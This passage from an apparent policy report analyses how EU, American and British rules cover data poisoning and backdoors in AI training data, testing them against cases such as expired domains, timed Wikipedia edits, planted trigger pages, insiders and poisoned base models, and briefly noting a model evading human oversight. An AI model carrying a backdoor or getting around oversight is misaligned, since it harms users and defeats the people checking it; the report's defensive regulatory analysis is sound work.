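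Some of the required practices would help against poisoning anyway, especially knowing where each batch came from. But the article does not specify how detailed that knowledge must be, and it does not require hashes, signatures or limits on write access. The one strict access control in the data rules protects confidentiality. Providers may use sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to look for bias, but they must restrict and document who can access it. The 2026 amendments moved this permission into a new Article 4a and left the quality criteria unchanged.

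The European Commission's summary of Article 10 is stricter than the law because it omits the words "to the best extent possible" from the requirement that datasets be "free of errors". The summary is not binding, but a compliance officer who read only the summary might think a single wrong label was illegal.

### Article 15(5) is a rule about security

The amendments did not change Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act separately lists attacks on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning.

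Articles 10 and 15 overlap only partly. If nearly every cow in a high-risk system's training photographs stands on grass, the data could fail to meet Article 10 even though nobody tampered with it. A backdoor hidden in otherwise good data falls under Article 15. If an intruder falsifies a batch of labels, the provider may have breached both articles.

The words "where appropriate" leave much of the decision to the provider, unless an authority or court disagrees. Measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act does not specify any. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, commented in 2024 that the Act does little to explain these attacks or what an appropriate response would be. A hospital that trains a system only on its own scans could reasonably decide that it needs no defence against expired domains, while a company that downloads images from a public list of web addresses would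 struggle to justify skipping a hash check.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker better than a dishonest engineer, who works for the provider and may have permission to edit the dataset. However, the list of attacks in the same paragraph isn't limited to third parties. A court would probably read it to include insiders, because otherwise the provider could ignore the people best placed to manipulate its data. The paragraph is also difficult to apply to planted web pages, because publishing a misleading page doesn't exploit a vulnerability in the usual sense, unless the developer's willingness to train on strangers' text counts as one.

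### Records, quality management and suppliers

Article 17 requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system. According to the wording on activeMind.legal, a law firm's site, the quality management system must include procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing, filtering and retaining data. A conscientious provider would include its rules on write access in those procedures. The Act does not prescribe these rules, and it lets smaller companies meet the duty in proportion to their size.

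The provider must also write technical documentation before sale and keep it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the origin of the datasets, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and the cybersecurity measures in place. The required contents are close to a provenance record, but a general description without a hash for each file could satisfy the Annex. Article 12 separately requires automatic logs, but these record what the finished system does in use, so they would not show who had changed a training example during development.

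Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union added breaches of this duty to the offences that carry fines. The article does not list datasets among the supplies it covers, although "components" might include them. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. A volunteer who publishes a free dataset therefore probably has no duty to the provider under this article.

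The amendments also clarified that when a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with the customer, who becomes the new provider, and disclose known limitations and failure modes, which would surely include a known backdoor. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use.

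### Who checks compliance

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess some systems themselves, but for others a notified body must take part. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
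| Other stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, credit or policing | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in most regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery rules require, once the Commission has added equivalent AI requirements to them | 2 August 2028 |

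Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it applies the official standards or specifications in full. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. According to the text on SpringLex, providers of most other stand-alone systems don't need a notified body. They examine their own documentation and quality management system and declare that both comply, without an audit.

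Makers of regulated products can sometimes avoid outside assessment too. If the law on their product lets them assess it themselves because they follow harmonised standards, they may still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The European Union made clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

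When a notified body assesses a system, Annex VII gives it full access to the training data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. If the data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. National authorities may also demand the datasets of a self-assessed system after it goes on sale. Both can therefore examine the data itself, though only as thoroughly as sampling allows.

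### The draft standards

European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards that turn the AI Act's general duties into checkable requirements. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. A standards seller's listing, iTeh's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that it went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after that stage was due. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the standard is published on time and the Commission cites it promptly, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to apply it.

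The draft has a clause on data poisoning, with separate parts for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. Another clause covers tests of a system's resistance to poisoning. The introduction acknowledges that no set of measures can stop every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. That flexibility is sensible for backdoor detection, which does not work reliably on large models, but it should not excuse a company from comparing hashes.

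The draft borrows an international definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness", both of which Article 10 covers. If an employee replaces one accurate record with another without permission, the dataset could still be accurate and complete, so a test based on this definition might miss the change that an access log is meant to catch.

The standard for Article 10, prEN 18284, is meant to provide ways to measure whether a dataset is relevant, representative, complete and correct. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work to September 2024, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* still listed a draft in July 2026. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by the mathematician who chairs the working group (Davenport, 2025), outlines a version with sections on poisoned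 data and poisoned annotations, both of which refer to the cybersecurity standard. A provider would therefore need both standards, and a delay to the cybersecurity standard would leave a gap in the data standard. A third standard, on quality management, is further ahead. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as EN 18286:2026, without the "pr" that marks a draft.

People who work with the data rules have mostly complained of uncertainty and a lack of expertise. Cooley reports that industry and member states worried about the missing standards because companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance. Davenport publicly asked for suggestions and papers, especially on how to govern a dataset throughout its life. His committee had not tried to standardise the permission to use sensitive data against bias, partly because its members lacked the knowledge and nobody could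 say how to test whether such use was "strictly necessary". Verma and colleagues found that many in the industry see documenting training data as slow and optional, which suggests a more basic problem, since a provider with no record of who labelled its data will have trouble with Article 10 whatever the standard requires.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Developers of large language models usually fall under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. All providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties, including the public training summary, but only those whose models pose "systemic risk" have a cybersecurity duty. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that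 the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Article 55 requires these companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention training data, but a recital lists datasets among the things a provider could secure. Because a poisoned dataset damages the model, a company would be unwise to assume that the duty covers only the finished parameters. The article also requires adversarial testing, which gives companies a reason to look for backdoors but does not guarantee that they will find them.

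The code of practice gives companies a way to meet Article 55. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* has an annex of security measures, and ten of the annex's objectives concern access to or copying of the parameters of unreleased models. Companies are to keep a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypt the copies to a stated strength, and limit how quickly anyone can extract information through software. Training data appears in only one line, under insider threats, where companies are to reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering".

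That line does not specify a method, frequency or required response. A company could claim to have checked whether it compared every file with an approved hash before each run or had an engineer look through a few records once a year. Background checks also focus mainly on theft. They cover employees and contractors who might reach the parameters or the systems that control access to them, but not someone who can only edit a fine-tuning dataset. The annex's general measures, such as multi-factor authentication, would still make it harder for an outsider to break into a data store.

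Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary. Companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while those that do not sign must show the Commission that they protect their models adequately by other means. The European Union describes the legal effect of such codes as limited and confirms that, unlike a harmonised standard, they do not create a presumption of conformity.

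Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents gave it early chances to consider how OpenAI handles security. Public discussion of both incidents focused on whether the company had to file a report, and neither case clarified how thoroughly a developer must check its training data for tampering.

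### Examples that a model reads at prediction time

The Act's definition of training data works well for most systems but is hard to apply to tabular foundation models. Suppose a bank has a table of 2,000 past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay. It could train a conventional model on the table, or give the table and the new application to a tabular foundation model, which would make a prediction without changing its parameters.

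The AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as data used "for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters" and input data as what a system receives and bases its output on. The bank's table is training data for the conventional model and has to meet Article 10. In the foundation model, the same table appears to be input data, which Article 10's criteria for training data do not cover. Yet Alparslan's experiments showed that a few falsified rows could reverse predictions in both kinds of model.

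The narrow reading is more likely to prevail because the definition refers expressly to fitting parameters. One could argue for a broader reading, since Article 10 exists to stop bad examples from producing bad decisions, and the rows in the bank's table serve as examples whether or not parameters are fitted to them. But that reading would be hard to limit. Every document that a chatbot consults influences its answer, so providers would have to vouch for material that their customers upload.

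Other duties partly fill the gap. If the bank buys a finished scoring system, it is a "deployer" under the Act, meaning an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer has no matching duty to remove errors, and one falsified row among 2,000 would not make the table unrepresentative. If the bank builds the system itself, it is the provider and must comply with Article 15. A falsified row may not be "data poisoning" under that article, because it is not in the training set, but it fits the separate category of inputs designed to make a model err.

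The draft cybersecurity standard goes further than the Act here. Its definition of a data poisoning attack, according to iTeh's sample of the text, includes poisoning data that a system uses or retrieves while making predictions. A standard cannot change the law's definition, but a bank that followed the standard would protect its table whichever model it chose. Legislators would still need to extend Article 10's quality criteria to labelled examples that a system consults when it makes a decision.

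### What other European laws add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to protect its integrity and confidentiality. If an intruder changes diagnoses in patient records that a hospital uses for training, the change is a personal data breach even if nobody copies the records. The GDPR covers only data about identifiable people, so it would usually not cover a planted document that contains a trigger phrase and gibberish.

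The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU, with its main duties due to apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must take care when they use other companies' components and list at least the main ones in a software bill of materials, which need not include datasets. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. This rule is now in both laws. A manufacturer relying on it should therefore include data poisoning in its risk assessment. Davenport points out that the AI Act also applies to systems outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the AI standards cannot simply reuse work done for the Cyber Resilience Act.

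NIS2, a directive on the security of networks and information systems, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. These organisations must manage security risks, including those from suppliers and poor access control, and report significant incidents. Training an AI model does not in itself bring a company under NIS2, but a company covered for another reason, such as running a cloud service, must protect the systems that hold its training data along with the rest of its network.

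### The five cases under European law

The law helps most against attacks that use expired domains when the victim is building a high-risk system. A swapped image under an old label is an error under Article 10, and a hash check is such an obvious precaution that a provider would struggle to satisfy Article 15 without it. But both duties fall on the provider, so a curator who only publishes a list of addresses has no duty under these articles to publish the hashes that the provider needs.

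The requirements for training on a Wikipedia snapshot depend largely on who uses it. A company training a high-risk system would have to consider the snapshot's origin and correct false statements as far as possible, which is a good reason to wait for volunteers to undo recent edits. Most developers that train on all of Wikipedia are making general-purpose models, to which Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly. If such a model poses systemic risk, comparing the snapshot with Wikipedia's edit history would be a sensible way to do the code's check for tampering. The AI Act contains no equivalent security duty for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

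Planted pages are the hardest case for the law as well as for the technical controls. The mild remarks in favour of one car maker might contain no errors, and a preference for Citroën would not normally trigger Article 10's bias checks, which concern harm to health, safety and fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination. Article 15 could apply to a planted backdoor, but it requires measures only where they are "appropriate". A provider could point out that nobody has a reliable way to find 250 such documents in a web crawl, though it would have less excuse for using no filters at all.

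The quality rule is poorly suited to insider threats, because an employee can poison a dataset without making it less relevant or representative. Article 15 probably covers insiders, although it refers to third parties. The code of practice covers them expressly, but its one line on training data provides for a check after the fact. Neither text requires a second person to approve changes or limits how many people can make them. An outsider who hijacks an employee's account is plainly an unauthorised third party, so the provider's duty is clearest in that case.

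Article 15's reference to pre-trained components covers a poisoned base model from a supplier. Article 25 requires a written agreement that gives the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs, which an ordinary customer with little bargaining power might not get. It is less certain that Article 10's quality criteria apply to the web text on which another company pretrained the model. If they do, the provider of a CV-screening program is answerable for billions of documents it has never seen. Otherwise, the criteria cover only the comparatively small dataset that the provider added.

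## What rules in the United States and Britain require

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general law like the EU's AI Act that requires developers to protect training data from poisoning. They rely on narrower laws, conditions in government contracts, the expectations of sector regulators and voluntary guidance. The guidance covers poisoning in the most detail. Legislators wrote most of the binding rules to protect other things, such as finished models or bank customers' records.

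| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Does it mention tampering with training data? | Does it require a specific control? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | No | No; companies write their own rules | The attorney general can sue; no audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | Apparently not | No; companies write their own rules | A state office will oversee it; no audit |
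| Federal Trade Commission Act | Law | No | No | The commission investigates selected companies |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Orders the Pentagon to set contract conditions | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| Medical device law | Law, with guidance from the regulator | Only in the guidance | A list of software components | The regulator reviews many devices before sale |
| Bank security guidelines | Standards that regulators can enforce | They cover the integrity of customer records | Banks must consider several | Bank examiners |
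| NIST's documents on AI security | Voluntary, and partly unfinished | Yes | No | Nobody |
| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, for those who choose to follow them | Nobody, unless a customer insists |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these larger companies to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

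Only one of the ten subjects the framework must cover is about cybersecurity, and it concerns protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The more natural reading covers only people who alter or copy the stored weights. A prosecutor could argue that poisoning the data also modifies the weights without permission, since training on that data changes them, but the company's own authorised training run makes that change.

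The framework must also address catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If a company lets AI agents write or clean the data for its next model, sabotage of that data could be such a risk, but the law does not tell the company how to prevent it.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also very high. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, and involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A backdoored drug checker that injured one pharmacy customer would be far below this threshold. Companies must report unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if somebody is hurt, and need not report planted documents they find and remove before training.

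SB 53 may help more against poisoning by enforcing the promises companies make in their own frameworks. If a company writes that two people must approve every change to its training data and then ignores the rule, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars companies from making materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can drop a promise by publishing the new framework and a reason for the change within 30 days. It may also remove security details from the public version, though it has to keep the full text for five years.

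New York's RAISE Act will add little to California's requirements. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two states now require identical frameworks, so New York's security duty should also cover only model weights. The act does create an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Both states' laws use the same computing threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law excludes companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. A company that builds a product on a poisoned base model therefore has no duty under it.

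Neither New York nor California kept an audit requirement. New York's original act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this requirement. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's own policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large companies in both states must instead publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a company could truthfully report that none did. The audit New York dropped would have checked compliance with the act, so it might not have examined training data.

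Congress could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that legislators dropped an attempt to pre-empt state AI laws from the last defence authorisation act, but that the next act could include another.

### False claims about security

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers most industries, though not banks, and it applies to AI companies even though the statute has no provisions on training data.

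A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a company advertises a coding assistant with the words "we check every training file against the original", but its download program never compares hashes. The FTC could bring a case over that sentence without finding a poisoned document, tracing a backdoor to it or showing that anyone was hurt, which are the hardest parts of a negligence claim. A slogan such as "we take security seriously" would be much harder to prove false.

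This approach is weak because a company can avoid most of the risk by promising nothing. Misleading omissions can also be deceptive, but a developer that never discusses its data gives the FTC little basis for a case. Enforcement against false claims could even make cautious companies disclose less.

The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair regardless of what the company said about it. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Customers cannot inspect a developer's training data, so they cannot avoid the harm. Showing that substantial harm is likely would be harder because so few real attacks are on record. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that poor data security can be unfair, but that case was about hackers who stole hotel guests' payment details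 from the Wyndham group. No public FTC case appears to deal with poisoned training data.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. GoDaddy, a web-hosting company that the FTC accused of overstating its security, agreed in 2025 to set up a full security programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. The FTC can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models built with customers' photographs. An order against an AI developer could therefore impose the outside checks that California and New York left out, though only after the FTC has accused the company of a violation.

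### What the Pentagon can demand from suppliers

Section 1513 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address insider threats, tampering and supply-chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning". It covers the data used to develop a system as well as the system's code and weights. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

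These conditions could also protect many people outside the armed forces. If a developer sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, better control of the training data would benefit every customer. The developer could instead train a separate military version, but that would be very expensive for a frontier model.

Congress left the choice of controls to the Pentagon. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should provide protection similar to that for national security systems. But the Pentagon must also weigh security against the downsides of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this balancing with a January 2026 memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins", and they expect the Pentagon to favour speed too. They advise Congress to press for a serious analysis of the risks.

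A companion provision, section 1512, required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI so that it resists "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says this section names data poisoning, but the enacted text uses that term only in section 1513. The Pentagon also had to give Congress a review of its AI security, including gaps in its existing measures, by 31 August 2026.

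#### Little to show so far

The Pentagon had to update Congress on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. It does not appear to have published a framework or a contract rule by early December, so suppliers cannot yet look up what they must do about poisoned data. The Pentagon does advise people who build or secure AI through its *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which includes tables of security priorities for data scientists and engineers. The guide can improve practice, but a supplier that ignores it breaches a contract only if the contract incorporates it.

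The programme that was supposed to enforce the new framework has also had a setback. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that Congress wanted the framework built into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses defence contractors that handle certain sensitive data. CMMC's second phase was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but in July the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended it to cut costs and bureaucracy. Contractors still have to assess themselves, but the Pentagon will not require the third-party certificates it had planned, according to Wakeman's (2026) *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*.

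Pentagon officials were still reviewing industry comments on CMMC reform in September, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). The following month, a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC as it stands, most contractors would assess their own compliance.

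CMMC was an awkward basis for rules on poisoning even before the suspension. Its core requirements come from a NIST standard for keeping sensitive government information confidential. A contractor could meet them and still train a model on planted web pages. Section 1513 would work against poisoning only if the Pentagon added requirements for integrity.

Another part of the act, section 1533, should eventually lead to assessments of AI models the Pentagon already uses. Basumallik and colleagues give a deadline of June 2027 for the assessment method and January 2028 for assessing major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. The January 2028 deadline would therefore not apply to a powerful model with a backdoor if only a small team used it, even for a sensitive task.

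#### Proposals for defence contractors

Two Senate bills would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, though neither is law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines the incidents it covers to include "poisoning, corruption, manipulation, or unauthorized alteration of training data". It also lists fine-tuning data, saved copies of models and the text a model retrieves while answering. An event can meet the definition without harming anyone. If a contractor found 250 planted documents before training, the discovery could count as an incident, though it would not under the EU's AI Act or SB 53.

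The other bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights and training, and any sabotage of their data or models. They would have to confirm the information at least every 90 days and report national security incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon would then know how many people could poison a supplier's data. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company that reported hundreds of people with write access would not have to reduce the number.

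### Medical devices and banking

Regulators in some industries can examine a company's security before anything goes wrong. These powers apply to the product or the institution, so they sometimes cover training data even though no statute singles it out.

#### A system that reads scans

Suppose a company trains software to detect tumours on scans, and an employee relabels a few hundred cancerous scans from one type of scanner as healthy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Since 2023, American law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to show the FDA that their processes give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. They must also have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale and supply a software bill of materials.

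The statute does not mention training data, and the bill of materials covers software components. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA includes data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider and asks them to describe how they collected and labelled their data. Guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it may face questions that delay its product, so the FDA's expectations carry more practical weight than advice from an agency that does not approve products.

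FDA reviewers mostly examine documents and test results that the company supplies. They might ask who could edit the labels, but they do not normally trace each scan to its source. Tests on separate, correctly labelled scans would probably expose the fault if they included enough scans from the affected scanner. These tests would miss a backdoor with a rarer trigger, such as a small mark that no ordinary scan contains.

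Retraining an AI medical device creates another opportunity for data tampering. The FDA can approve a plan in advance that lets a manufacturer update the device without seeking approval each time. The manufacturer must explain in the plan how it will manage the new data and test the updated device. The plan can include checks for tampering, but FDA reviewers may never see the later datasets.

#### A model that approves loans

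A bank that trains a lending model on its own customers' repayment records has a clearer duty to prevent tampering. Security guidelines from American bank regulators, based on a 1999 financial privacy law, require banks to protect the integrity of customer information as well as its confidentiality. Each bank must consider a list of measures and adopt those that suit it. The list includes access controls, separation of duties and dual control (a second person's approval).

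These are some of the best controls against a dishonest insider, and bank examiners can ask for evidence that a bank uses them. Banks must also oversee service providers that handle customer information, including any outside company that prepares the repayment records for training, and require appropriate safeguards in their contracts.

When the same bank buys a customer-service assistant trained on web pages, the guidelines do not require anyone to protect the integrity of those pages, because they are not information about the bank's customers. Examiners can still ask how the bank chose and tested the assistant. The model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011 advised banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate the model and examine the quality of its data. If a bank buys a model, those people may have no access to the data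 and would have to rely on testing.

### What NIST has finished

NIST's documents discuss poisoning directly. Private companies can ignore them, though doing so might count against them in a negligence case.

The most settled guidance is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the current edition as final on 24 March 2025. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning aimed at particular inputs and from backdoors. It also describes defences, including hashes for datasets downloaded from the web. NIST intended it to give engineers and policymakers a common vocabulary, so it does not require companies to use any particular defence. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* quotes a NIST official who praised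 an edition of the taxonomy for being clear about the limitations of many defences. This clarity helps buyers assess suppliers' claims to have solved the problem.

The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Even when finished, it will only help organisations set priorities. The preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Poisoning falls mainly under securing AI systems, which includes securing the data they learn from. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In November the project's page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

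The control overlays could have more force because they draw on NIST's main catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies have to use for their own systems. The catalogue already includes least privilege, separation of duties, integrity checks and provenance. An overlay selects controls for a particular purpose and explains how to apply them. An overlay for training data might specify that separation of duties covers anyone who can change a dataset or the program that filters it. An agency could then require those controls for a system it builds or buys.

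NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The developer overlay matters most for poisoning because developers choose the pretraining data and do much of the fine-tuning. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. As of August, according to the project page, NIST still had not issued a first full public draft. Until it does, a federal buyer who wants controls on training data has to write them into the contract without an official template.

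### Britain's voluntary code

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025, gives more concrete advice on poisoned web data than any binding rule in either country. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.

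The code is based on the realistic assumption that developers will often discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. Developers who follow it therefore have to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. They should record at least the source, such as each web page's address, and the date and time of collection. These records are mainly useful after someone has exposed a campaign of planted pages.

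Other provisions deal with changes after collection. Developers have to protect training data from unauthorised access, keep development in a separate environment and apply least privilege there. They also have to check and clean data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. They must publish cryptographic hashes for model components they pass on to others.

A record of a page's address and collection time is weaker evidence than a hash of its content. An investigator could learn from it that a developer had visited an expired domain on 3 March, but not what the new owner had put there. The code also lets developers decide which checks are good enough. A developer could comply by running a crude filter and keeping excellent records, even if the filter caught none of the planted pages.

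The British government wanted the code to become an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world. ETSI published a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and divides them into requirements that an assessor can check individually. It remains voluntary, and because it is separate from prEN 18282, following it creates no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

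A customer could make the ETSI standard binding by writing it into a contract. For example, a British hospital might require a supplier to meet the standard and pay for an independent assessment. The supplier would then have to show the assessor its source records and access rules, and could be in breach of contract if it had none. This is probably the quickest way to give the code some force, but it works only where buyers know about the standard and can insist on it.

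### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three broader bills on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December 2026. The news site Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations might reveal a poisoned model, but the act would not require developers to control their data. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator could use that power to ask for change logs or filter tests. If it tested only the finished model, it could easily miss a backdoor.

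The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If their job includes security during training, they could see more easily than a visiting auditor who can change a dataset and whether staff follow the rules. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That could help a company whose network was damaged by somebody else's backdoored agent, since the agent's developer did not intend the attack, but courts would have to decide whether the rule applies when a poisoner did. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

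### The five cases under American and British rules

No binding security rule in the United States or Britain covers the expired-domain, timed-edit or planted-pages cases for an ordinary chatbot. A developer may download images without checking hashes, train on a Wikipedia snapshot as soon as it appears, or collect comments from any website that allows it. The FTC could act if the developer lied about its precautions, and injured people might sue. Medical devices are a partial exception, because their makers must have adequate security processes whatever the source of the data.

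Binding rules cover some insiders. American banks have to consider controls that would stop one employee from altering customer records, and Britain's version of the GDPR requires organisations to protect the integrity of personal data. Neither rule covers a contractor who writes harmful example conversations for a general chatbot, unless the examples contain information about real people. SB 53's duty to protect model weights probably does not cover that contractor either.

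Rules on suppliers have even more gaps. A bank must supervise companies that handle its customers' information, and a device maker must list the software it uses, but neither duty requires a supplier to prove that a dataset is intact. Section 1513 could eventually fill this gap for the Pentagon's suppliers. A hospital office or small business that downloads a poisoned model for everyday work can rely only on its contract, if it has one, and on whatever the supplier chose to promise.

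## Whether the controls should be compulsory

Most developers of ordinary chatbots can decide for themselves how carefully to guard their training data. The argument for taking that choice away from them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm from a poisoned model falls partly on people who never chose to use it.
2. Buyers cannot see whether a developer protected its data.
3. Some effective controls are known, and an outsider can check that a developer uses them.
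4. The law should therefore require those controls.

The premises are largely true, but they support compulsion only for some controls and some companies.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The customer injured by the pharmacy's drug checker did not buy the model and had no say in its training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such losses as externalities, costs a transaction imposes on people outside it. A company has little financial reason to prevent losses it does not bear.

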